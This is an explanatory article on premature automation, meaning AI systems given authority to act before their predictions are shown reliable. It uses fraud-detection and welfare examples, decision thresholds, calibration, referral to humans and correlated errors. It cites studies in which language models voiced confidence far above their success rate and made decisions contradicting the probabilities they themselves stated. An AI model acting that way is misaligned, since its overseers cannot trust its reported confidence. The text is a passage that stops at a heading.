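# Premature automation: deploying AI before its predictions are reliable enough for the task

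## What is premature automation?

Premature automation means giving a system authority to act before there is adequate evidence that its predictions are reliable enough for the task. The system might be a fraud detector that blocks bank cards, a program that stops welfare payments, or a weapon that picks its own targets. In each case the system's estimate leads directly to an action, and people bear the consequences if the estimate is wrong. Reliability here means how consistently a system gives acceptable results across the cases and conditions it meets in use, which can be much worse than its best or average test score.

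Two older lines of research are relevant to the idea. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) split decisions into parts and ask which parts a machine can take over. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, ask what goes wrong when engineers and managers automate a job carelessly. The phrase "premature automation" has no settled meaning yet. A minister in Gabon's government recently used it to mean a whole country adopting AI too early, which partly overlaps with the sense above.

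### The four parts of a decision

When someone taps a bank card in a shop, the bank has a moment to approve or refuse the payment. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses card fraud to explain the difference between prediction and judgment. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes a whole decision by adding data before those two steps and action after them. The essay is about armies, but its scheme fits a bank just as well.

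The data are the bank's records, including the amount, the shop, the time, the customer's earlier purchases and past frauds. The prediction is an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, which the bank can't see directly. A system might put the chance at 3 per cent. Prediction in this sense need not concern the future, since the payment is already either honest or fraudulent. Judgment is deciding how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a thief through. The action is approving or refusing the payment. Any later complaint or disputed charge becomes data for future decisions.

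A bank that knew for certain which payments were fraudulent would barely need judgment, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. It would approve the honest ones and refuse the rest. Only because the prediction is uncertain does the bank have to weigh a false positive (a flag raised where nothing is wrong) against a false negative (a real fraud that gets through). They write the choice as

max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

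where x is the action, θ is the true state of affairs (honest or fraudulent), and s is the signal that the prediction system supplies. F(θ | s) is the set of probabilities the bank holds once it has the signal, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x when the truth is θ. In words: for each possible action, average its payoffs over the states that might be true, weighted by how likely each one is, and take the action with the highest average.

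Textbook decision theory takes u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues treat it as something a person has to work out, which takes time and effort. The bank can get u wrong by giving too little weight to customers stranded at the till. It can also get F wrong, because the system assigns a 3 per cent chance of fraud to a group of payments of which 20 per cent are thefts. Premature automation concerns errors in F, and whether anyone had checked for them.

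The 2019 chapter also assumes that only people can supply u. That assumption is weaker now that developers train language models on people's ratings of answers, which amounts to estimating preferences from data. This does little to justify hasty deployment, though, because an estimate of what people want is also a prediction and needs evidence that it is reliable.

### Good or poor data, clear or difficult judgment

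Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that whether a machine can take over a task depends on the data available and on how hard the judgment is. They combine these two factors into four categories and give a military example of each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

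The top left cell contains the easy cases, such as ordering spare parts, which has an agreed purpose and years of orderly records. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of many such tasks, both military and civilian. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, states the conditions more precisely. Someone must be able to write the decision in advance as "if X then Y", and there must be plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Video games meet both conditions because the aim is to score points and there are millions of earlier games to learn from.

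In the bottom-left cell, the data are available but nobody can specify the right action in advance. This is common in medicine. Treatment for diabetes, depression or hypertension varies a lot with the patient, although some other diagnoses lead to one standard treatment that a developer could specify beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues give an example from radiology in which a machine predicts that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge the value of doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those three cases. People therefore make the decisions in this cell using the machine's predictions, and Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that guiding and auditing the machine takes them a lot of effort.

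Strategy and command are in the bottom-right cell, where information is poor and people disagree about goals. Few would hand such decisions to a machine, so premature automation is fairly unlikely there.

That leaves the top right, which Goldfarb and Lindsay label "automation risk". The machine has a specific goal but acts on wrong predictions because its data are limited or unreliable. Their example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false positive.

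The scheme is based on reasoning about where machines should do well, not on measurements, and the boundaries between its cells are not sharp. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that a ride-hailing firm could automate route-finding and billing but still needed a human driver's judgment for safety in crowded streets, and driverless taxis have since shifted that boundary. The labels "plentiful" and "sparse" can also mislead if read as describing volume. The essay counts biased, irrelevant and manipulated data as poor, and the later *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses the phrase "quality data", so a bank with a billion payment records from the wrong country belongs on the right-hand side.

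Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. Several concern data. Large sets of paired inputs and outputs must exist, and the pattern to learn must not change quickly. Others are closer to judgment, such as clear goals with clear feedback, some tolerance for error, and no need for a detailed explanation of each decision. Card fraud detection does well on most of these conditions but badly on the need for a stable pattern, because thieves change their methods.

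### Why the risky cell is tempting

Two examples of Lindsay's "if X then Y" are *if the payment is fraudulent, refuse it* and *if the household doesn't qualify, stop the benefit*. Hardly anyone would object to either rule, and a programmer could write the second half of each in a minute. The hard part is finding out whether X is true, and the rule doesn't show how hard that is. People notice when judgment is difficult because they argue about it in meetings, but poor data can go unnoticed until the system is in use. So a manager who asks "do we know what we want this to do?" gets a confident yes, and may take it to mean that the system can do it.

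A clear goal also appeals to people who want to centralise decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that once someone has specified a judgment, it can apply to a very large number of cases, which increases the incentive to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. An official who distrusts the discretion of hundreds of caseworkers can replace it with one rule. The official gains control immediately, but the rule is only as good as the predictions it uses, and errors in those predictions show up later in the cases of individual households.

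The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically, shows that a clear goal is not enough to make automation reliable. Lindsay recounts the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing. The software had to recognise missiles and tell them from decoys, but its designers would have to guess the characteristics of both, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of battle. No one could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Military software usually becomes dependable because programmers repair it in the field, and a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

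The programme stayed at the research stage, so nobody ever gave the system authority to act. Parnas was also judging the software of his day, and Lindsay grants that modern machine learning looks more impressive and less brittle. The objection about testing still applies, however, because a better learning method does not provide realistic examples of a war that hasn't happened.

Parnas also reported that people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research. Lindsay sees the same incentives in today's military AI. Armed services and contractors gain from overselling it, the gains go to a few while the risks are spread thinly over many people, and most policymakers can't evaluate the technical claims. One insider's testimony and a plausible account of motives are weak evidence of how often overselling leads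 to premature deployment. They are still a good reason not to treat an organisation's enthusiasm for a system as a sign that it works.

### What the definition covers

The four cells sort tasks by their nature, but whether automation is premature depends on what people have checked. Automation is premature when a system gets authority to act before there is adequate evidence that acting on its predictions works better, in the conditions of use, than the available alternative.

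The cells are a guide to where premature automation is likely, but it can happen even in the safest one, for example if a bank with ten years of clean records switches on an untested model. A task can also move out of the risky cell if someone collects the missing data and runs the tests.

The definition covers only models with authority to act, such as one that declines suspicious payments rather than putting them in a queue for an analyst. Authority is a matter of degree, though. If the analyst has ten seconds per case and agrees with the model every time, the model is effectively making the decision. "In the conditions of use" means that a good score on another company's customers is not enough. "The available alternative" might be trained staff, an older rule, or no check at all, and each of those makes mistakes too. How much evidence is adequate depends on how reliable the system has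 to be, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Automation can be premature even when it turns out well. Suppose a bank buys a fraud model and switches it on without any trial, and after six months losses are down and complaints are flat. The automation was still premature when the bank switched it on. If ten banks each buy an untested model with an even chance of working, about five will have a good year and five a bad one, though all ten made the same decision on the same information. Under a definition based on results, half of them would count as prudent. Such a definition also couldn't help an eleventh bank decide today, because that bank has no results yet.

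Good results after a premature deployment are evidence of the system's reliability, and at some point continuing to use it is no longer premature, even though starting was. How soon that happens depends on which outcomes are recorded. A bank that refuses a payment as suspected fraud may never learn whether it was legitimate, so six months without apparent problems can leave the bank with little evidence about false positives.

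In the second case the bank is careful. For a year it runs the model on live payments and records the outputs without acting on them, a procedure called a silent trial. The model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the existing staff, and it wrongly flags about one honest payment in 1,000. The bank switches it on. In the first week it refuses a traveller's card and leaves the traveller stranded abroad without money. That is a bad outcome, and the launch was still not premature, because the trial had told the bank to expect about ten wrong refusals in every 10,000 honest payments and the bank had reason to think the old arrangement was worse. (Whether the bank should compensate the traveller is a separate matter. Liability can reasonably follow outcomes even where blame for the decision doesn't.)

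Chance could easily explain twelve wrong refusals in the first 10,000 honest payments, but sixty would more likely mean that the trial did not match the conditions of use. Whether the launch was premature then depends on the reason for the mismatch. If the bank ran its trial in one region and launched across the country, it lacked the relevant evidence and the launch was premature. But the launch was sound if customers' habits changed sharply and without warning the week after it, though leaving the model running would then be a mistake.

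Whether a launch is premature depends partly on the alternative, so a critic who wants to keep the staff in place has to count the staff's errors too. This makes it harder to call every launch premature just because evidence is never complete. Sincere confidence is not enough to justify a launch, though. A manager may honestly believe that a system works because the vendor said so, but that belief is not adequate evidence.

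### Neighbouring ideas

Premature automation differs from automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Algorithm Aversion Among United States Military Academy Cadets* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations and contrasts it with algorithm aversion, which is distrusting automated outputs too early. Both are faults in how people respond to a system already in use, whereas premature automation is a fault in the decision to deploy the system with that much authority. Premature automation can happen with no person in the loop, and a person can over-trust a system whose makers tested it thoroughly. Automation bias and premature automation make each other worse, because an organisation that deploys early often relies on its staff to catch the errors.

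Giving a system the wrong goal is a different problem from premature automation. Suppose the bank sets no penalty for refusing an honest customer. Even if its probabilities are excellent, the system will refuse people on the slightest suspicion. In the notation above, the error is in u rather than F, so somebody has to change the payoffs; more testing of the predictions won't fix it. The two problems are harder to tell apart when a system learns from a recorded proxy for what people care about, because it then appears to have the wrong goal when the problem began in the data.

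Premature automation is also different from job loss. A thoroughly proven system may put a whole department out of work, which can be a serious harm but isn't premature automation. Deploying an unproven system may create jobs, because people are needed to answer complaints and correct the records. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for human judgment to rise as prediction becomes less expensive, because the two are complements.

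The closest earlier concept comes from human factors research. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse occurs when operators rely on automation too much, and disuse when they neglect automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. Abuse, as they defined it, occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, so that operators are left with whatever tasks haven't been automated.

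Abuse and premature automation are both the fault of the people who decide to automate, rather than the operators. Those people commit abuse when they neglect how automation will affect the operators' work, and they automate prematurely when the system's predictions are not yet reliable enough for the task. A plant manager could install a control system with an impeccable record and still commit abuse by leaving the operators with nothing to do except watch a screen for a fault that comes once a year. The same haste can produce both problems, and Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse encourages later misuse and disuse.

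### A different use: countries that adopt AI too early

In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation* (February 2026), Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy and innovation, gives the phrase a broader meaning. He uses it for the risk that a country embraces AI before it has the digital infrastructure, institutions, productive capabilities and capacity to absorb displaced workers that it needs to benefit. He models the term on "premature deindustrialization", the economist Dani Rodrik's name for developing countries losing manufacturing jobs before they had gained the full growth from them.

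Part of Doumba's argument is about reliability. Where public registries are on paper, payment systems are fragmented and data governance is poor, models learn from poor inputs and their errors spread at scale. Doumba writes that automated eligibility systems have denied public services to people entitled to them because the underlying registries were incomplete, and that governments introduced algorithmic decisions before there was any way to appeal. He calls these "sequencing failures, not technological breakdowns". They are Goldfarb and Lindsay's risky cell at the scale of a state, because everyone agrees that eligible families should get the benefit but the records don't show which families are eligible. A related Brookings piece, *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI*, opens with a community hospital in Gabon where the patient register is handwritten and nurses sometimes misplace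 whole patient histories.

The rest of his argument is about economic development and does not depend on whether the predictions are accurate. About 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year and only about three million find formal jobs, so automating call centres, logistics or back-office finance could eliminate jobs before new ones replace them. Countries might also end up exporting raw data and importing finished algorithms, while most of the value goes to other countries.

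Doumba recommends digitising and connecting records before automating decisions, with pilots and labour impact assessments along the way. His argument deserves stronger evidence than he gives. He names no particular eligibility system that went wrong. His main success story, Brazil's public payments system Pix, shows how good digital foundations can help a latecomer, but a payments network isn't evidence that waiting to adopt AI is beneficial.

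The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (August 2026) is much more hopeful. The Bank suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It also estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. This weakens Doumba's case on employment somewhat, though perhaps not by much if the jobs at risk are among the scarce formal ones. The Bank makes its promise conditional on governments acting quickly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality, and Doumba would put much the same things first. They differ mainly in urgency, as the Bank is more worried about countries falling behind and Doumba about them starting too soon.

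A country's general readiness for AI doesn't determine whether a particular system is ready. A ministry that keeps its registries on paper lacks adequate evidence that an automated benefits system depending on them would be reliable enough. The same ministry might have adequate evidence for a tool that maps crop yields without using the registries, provided someone has tested the tool on local fields.

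## How reliable must a prediction be before a machine acts on it?

The answer depends on how much good a correct action does and how much harm a wrong one does. Consider a welfare agency with a system that estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent and can stop the payment. Let B be the gain from stopping a fraudulent payment and C the harm from stopping an honest one, each compared with leaving the payment alone. On average, stopping the payment does more good than harm when

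p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

The action threshold is C / (B + C), where C is the harm done by acting wrongly and B is the benefit of acting correctly. If stopping payment on an honest claim does nine times as much harm as stopping payment on a fraudulent one does good, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the system should leave alone any claim that is less likely than that to be fraudulent. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

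The rule has long been used in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer applied it to work out how probable a disease must be before a doctor treats it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the difference treatment makes to someone with the disease and H is the harm it does to someone without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives standards of proof in the same way. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a conviction needs a 90 per cent probability of guilt, while a civil case in which both mistakes are equally bad needs 50 per cent.

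Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same thing twice. If "disease" means a future blood clot, and the harm of leaving the patient untreated is that clot, the clot enters both the probability and the payoff. A fraud team would make a similar mistake if it raised its estimate of p because a claim was large and then counted the claim's size again in B.

The threshold can also be very low. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who may drop out. They assign a loss of 100 to unnecessary academic support and 1,000 to failing to step in before a dropout, so the college should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is above 9 per cent. This policy would be right even if most of the students it helped would have stayed anyway. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model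 is reliable enough before deciding what the machine will do with its output. For example, a 30 per cent chance of fraud may justify a letter asking for a payslip but not stopping payments.

### When the thing predicted is rare

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent (the base rate). The system catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and clears 95 per cent of the honest ones.

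| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 9,495 claims correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. But only 90 of the 585 claims it flags are fraudulent, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because nearly all the claims are legitimate, and a program that approved every claim would be 99 per cent accurate.

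If the agency stopped all 585 payments, it would gain 90B from the frauds and lose 495 × 9B, or 4,455B, from the honest claims. It would do far better with no system. To reach 90 per cent precision while still catching 90 frauds, the system could wrongly flag only ten honest claims, so it would have to clear about 99.9 per cent of them. Its error rate on honest claims would have to fall by a factor of fifty, and confirming this would take thousands of test cases. Even then the agency would only break even, because ten wrongful stops at 9B each cancel the gain from 90 frauds.

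The improved system would miss ten frauds and wrongly stop ten honest payments. The ratio of milder to worse mistakes depends on how the probabilities are spread across the cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a 90 per cent threshold does not necessarily produce nine milder mistakes for every worse one.

A test can hide this problem if it uses a different base rate. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, the original system would have a precision of 95 per cent. A vendor could report that figure truthfully, but it would be a poor guide to the system's precision at an agency where one claim in 100 is fraudulent.

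Low precision across all the flags doesn't rule out automating some of them, because the threshold applies to each claim and precision is an average. Suppose 60 of the 585 flagged claims have much higher scores than the rest, and 57 of those 60 are fraudulent. Stopping payment on only those 60 gains 57B and loses 27B. The other 525 flags contain 33 frauds, about 6 per cent, so the agency shouldn't act on them automatically. To separate the two groups, the agency needs scores that match the actual probability of fraud.

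### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, on about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance, and so on. An agency can run the same check by grouping past claims by score and working out what share at each score were fraudulent.

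Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the example above, a system that gave every claim a 1 per cent chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't tell which claims were more likely to be fraudulent. A system can also rank cases fairly well while its probabilities are badly wrong.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found this second fault in ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They had it pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated as at least 50 per cent likely to be within its reach. After they removed 13 unsuitable problems, its average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. The ranking was still informative, since a solved problem scored higher than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time, and the 17 problems with scores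 of 75 per cent or more included four of the nine successes. A mathematician could sensibly use such scores to choose where to start. But the model solved only three of the nine problems with scores of 80 per cent or more, so a rule that treated those scores as probabilities would have failed badly. The gap was probably larger than it would be on a random set, because the model had chosen problems it was optimistic about.

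A model's calibration also varies with the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested how agents answer questions from evidence, the same model was about 98 per cent confident and right about 82 per cent of the time. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. The agency would therefore have to check calibration on its own claims. If it found that 40 per cent of the claims scored at 90 per cent were fraudulent, it could treat a score of 90 per cent as a 40 per cent chance of fraud for as long as that relationship held.

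A model that gives a good probability may still choose the wrong action. Yamin and colleagues told six small language models the costs of each mistake and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Stating the costs also changed their probabilities, although the evidence was the same. Larger models do better on such tests, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, even when their own confidence implied they should decline. It's safer to take only the probability from the model and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

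### Referring cases to a person

So far the system has had to either stop a payment or let it through. It could instead abstain and refer the case to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the standard rule for abstaining in papers of 1957 and 1970. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of c, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the loss from a referral is 0.2, so the machine answers only when that probability is above 80 per cent.

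The rule changes slightly when one mistake is worse than the other, and *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) works out the general form. Suppose a missed fraud counts as a loss of 1, a wrongly stopped payment as 9 and a referral to a caseworker as 0.2. If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, the expected loss is p for paying it, 9 × (1 − p) for stopping it and 0.2 for referring it. The agency minimises its expected loss by paying when p is below 20 per cent, stopping the payment when p is above about 98 per cent, and referring everything in between.

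The threshold for stopping a payment without a person was 90 per cent when the agency had no caseworkers, and it is 98 per cent now that the machine can refer cases to them. When a referral costs little, the machine has to be more certain before it acts alone. As the cost rises, the middle range in which cases are referred shrinks, and at a cost of 0.9 it disappears. This cost includes delay and caseworkers' mistakes as well as wages, so the right threshold for an agency with overworked staff may be further below 98 per cent than the agency thinks.

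Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that in practice they never are. The rule can also miss novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these from ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports more than one answer. An ambiguous claim gets a middling score and goes to a caseworker, but a claim involving a kind of income absent from the training data may score 99 per cent, and the rule then lets the machine act. Catching such claims requires a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data.

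### Comparing the machine with people

The action threshold compares stopping a payment with leaving it alone. If people already check the claims, the machine should also do better than they do. Suppose the agency's staff catch 50 of the 100 frauds and wrongly stop three honest payments. If wrongly stopping an honest payment does nine times as much harm as stopping a fraud does good (B), the staff's net benefit is 50B − 27B = 23B, before wages. A machine that caught 90 frauds and wrongly stopped five honest payments would have a net benefit of 45B. The machine would do better overall despite harming more honest people, which some would take as a reason to reconsider the ratio. Above a ratio of 20, the staff would do better than the machine, but both would do more harm than good, so the agency should leave the claims unchecked.

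This comparison should include wages, because a machine can check an extra claim for almost nothing. It should also include speed, though the value of speed varies a lot between tasks. A bank that takes an hour to decide on a card payment loses either the money or the customer, so a fast system can be worth using even if a careful analyst would make fewer mistakes. A benefits office loses much less by taking an extra day.

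C, the harm done by a mistaken action, depends partly on whether someone can undo the mistake. If the agency restores a wrongly stopped payment within two days, with arrears, the harm might fall from 9B to B and the threshold from 90 per cent to 50. If the family has lost its home in the meantime, paying the arrears doesn't repair the damage. An agency can therefore act on less reliable predictions if it chooses a milder action, such as holding a payment for two days while it asks for a document. But it has to estimate honestly how many wrongly affected people will get the decision reversed.

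Software that appears to have an undo function may not reverse an action's effects outside the software. Many frameworks for AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools) save checkpoints so that a failed agent can restart from an earlier state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that restoring the agent does not undo these outside effects, and that the restored agent may send a payment a second time. They examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. A language model did the annotation, so the count is approximate.

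The comparison is also easier when there is a safe alternative. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, the decision-maker can always choose an action whose payoff is known and doesn't depend on what turns out to be true. Passing a claim to a caseworker comes close to that. A car travelling at speed on a motorway has no equivalent, because braking to a halt in the lane is dangerous too.

### What an average leaves out

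The calculations above use one error rate for all honest claimants. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 have irregular incomes, and the system wrongly flags 270 of them, or 30 per cent. It flags 225 of the other 9,000, or 2.5 per cent. The total is still 495 and the system still clears 95 per cent of honest claims, but an honest claimant with an irregular income is twelve times as likely as the others to be falsely accused. If the agency knows this, it can send that group's claims to caseworkers.

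*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares six imaginary systems for driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so an operator could keep each out of the conditions it handles badly. Two others are the hardest to use safely because their failures follow no simple pattern. None of the six would be fit to drive everywhere, but the first two might be good enough for some journeys.

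An average also conceals whether mistakes happen separately or together. Imagine a system that makes 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. It will make about 100 mistakes and almost never more than 140. Now imagine a system with a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes all 10,000 decisions wrong. The expected number of mistakes is again 100. But 99 times out of 100 there are none, so a short pilot would probably look perfect, and in the remaining case an appeals office with the staff to correct 100 mistakes receives 10,000. Human caseworkers share misconceptions too, especially if they had the same training, but they seldom all make the same mistake on the same day. (A shared flaw does have one advantage, which is that an engineer who finds it can correct it everywhere at once.)

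*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule shared across organisations can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because they all fail together. If every lender buys the same model, an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects cannot get a loan from any other.

Correlated errors also limit the value of a second opinion from another machine. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared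 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Those last figures probably overstate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can agree because some questions are easy and others hard, so whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. An event that surprises every sensible forecaster will push all their errors in the same direction. But for an agency hoping that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, the cause matters less than whether both are wrong about the same claims.

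Errors also accumulate when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Under the same assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s as ln(s) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent lengthens the task it can finish half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. A 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps also requires about 99.9 per cent accuracy per step.

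Real tasks depart from these assumptions in both directions. A system that notices its mistakes can recover from them, while one false belief early on can spoil everything that follows. Wang and colleagues found that in 72 per cent of failed runs the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much deliberate checking can achieve. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It asked for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

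pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the winning move must lead by four votes, the wrong move is chosen about once in 100 million times, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly about 99 times in 100. The formula assumes that the votes are independent, so a mistake that the model makes every time would still win the vote. Few office tasks can be divided, as the puzzle can, into small steps that each have one correct answer.

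One cannot safely work out how an AI agent will perform at 90 or 99 per cent reliability from how it performs at 50 per cent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the tasks agents completed with 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which would let one calculate the task length for any success rate. He withdrew that idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a curve with a falling failure rate fitted the data better. He noted that two curves which fit about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length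 they imply at 99 per cent success.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such curves can't reveal whether the failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain. Running the same tasks repeatedly can help distinguish this effect from a real fall, but only under further assumptions. An organisation that needs 99 per cent reliability has to measure it directly.

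### When the costs have no price

This depends on the ratio of C to B, and many people doubt that the harm of a wrongful accusation can be quantified. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, states that in most applications the gain and the loss are unknown and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the ratio varies between clinicians and between patients. Medicine can partly address this by letting patients choose, because the patient who may benefit from a treatment is also the one it may harm. In fraud detection, the agency gets the gain and the claimant bears the harm, so an agency that sets the ratio by itself has a reason to set it too low.

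But an agency that acts on a prediction has put some limit on the ratio, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* works out the implied ratio from the threshold. A doctor who treats patients once their risk of disease reaches 5 per cent is judging a missed case to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. For the fraud system with 15 per cent precision, stopping all 585 payments makes sense only if 90B exceeds 495C, so C must be less than about a fifth of B. A minister may have no idea how to measure the harm of a wrongful accusation and still be sure that the harm of cutting off an honest family is more than a fifth of the benefit of catching a fraud.

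A rough range for the threshold is often enough. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a paper on screening for opioid misuse, compares each classifier with treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold from 5 to 50 per cent. If one option is best throughout the plausible range, nobody has to choose an exact threshold. Yamin and colleagues train models to make no decision when one of the costs is missing, which is right if nothing is known about that cost. But even if people agree only that C is at least as large as B, the threshold must be at least 50 per cent, which rules out stopping a payment on a 30 per cent chance of fraud.

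A deeper objection is that a wrongful accusation is an injustice no amount of recovered money can make up for. Taken literally, this makes C infinite and the threshold 100 per cent, so no caseworker could ever stop a payment and no court could ever convict, which few people would accept. A more plausible version is that a high probability is the wrong kind of reason to accuse someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and there is no evidence of which one didn't take part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict any of them on that basis alone. The same objection seems to apply to accusing a claimant of fraud because a model puts the chance at 95 per cent based on neighbourhood and family size.

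Philosophers disagree about how far this objection goes, since all evidence depends on placing a person in some group, even if only the group of people a witness picked out. The legal scholar Dale Nance proposes that the evidence should be about as complete as a conscientious investigation would make it. An agency can follow that advice without settling the philosophical question, by asking the claimant for payslips before it stops payments. Under this view, passing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, so the objection gives no support to a system that falls short of it.

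## Why can poor data make an unreliable system look ready?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the system's error rates are known. In practice, an organisation estimates them by setting aside some past cases from its own records, running the system on them, and counting how often the predictions match the records. If the records are wrong in some consistent way, the system learns the error in training, and its wrong predictions count as correct in the test because the test answers come from the same records.

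Suppose the welfare agency's files label a claim as fraudulent whenever the claimant failed to answer two letters. A model trained on those files will learn to find people who don't answer letters, and it might match 98 per cent of the labels in the cases set aside for testing. The agency would take that to mean the model detects fraud with 98 per cent accuracy.

Medicine has some of the best evidence on this problem because hospitals keep detailed records and outside researchers have tested commercial models on their own patients.

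### The Epic sepsis model

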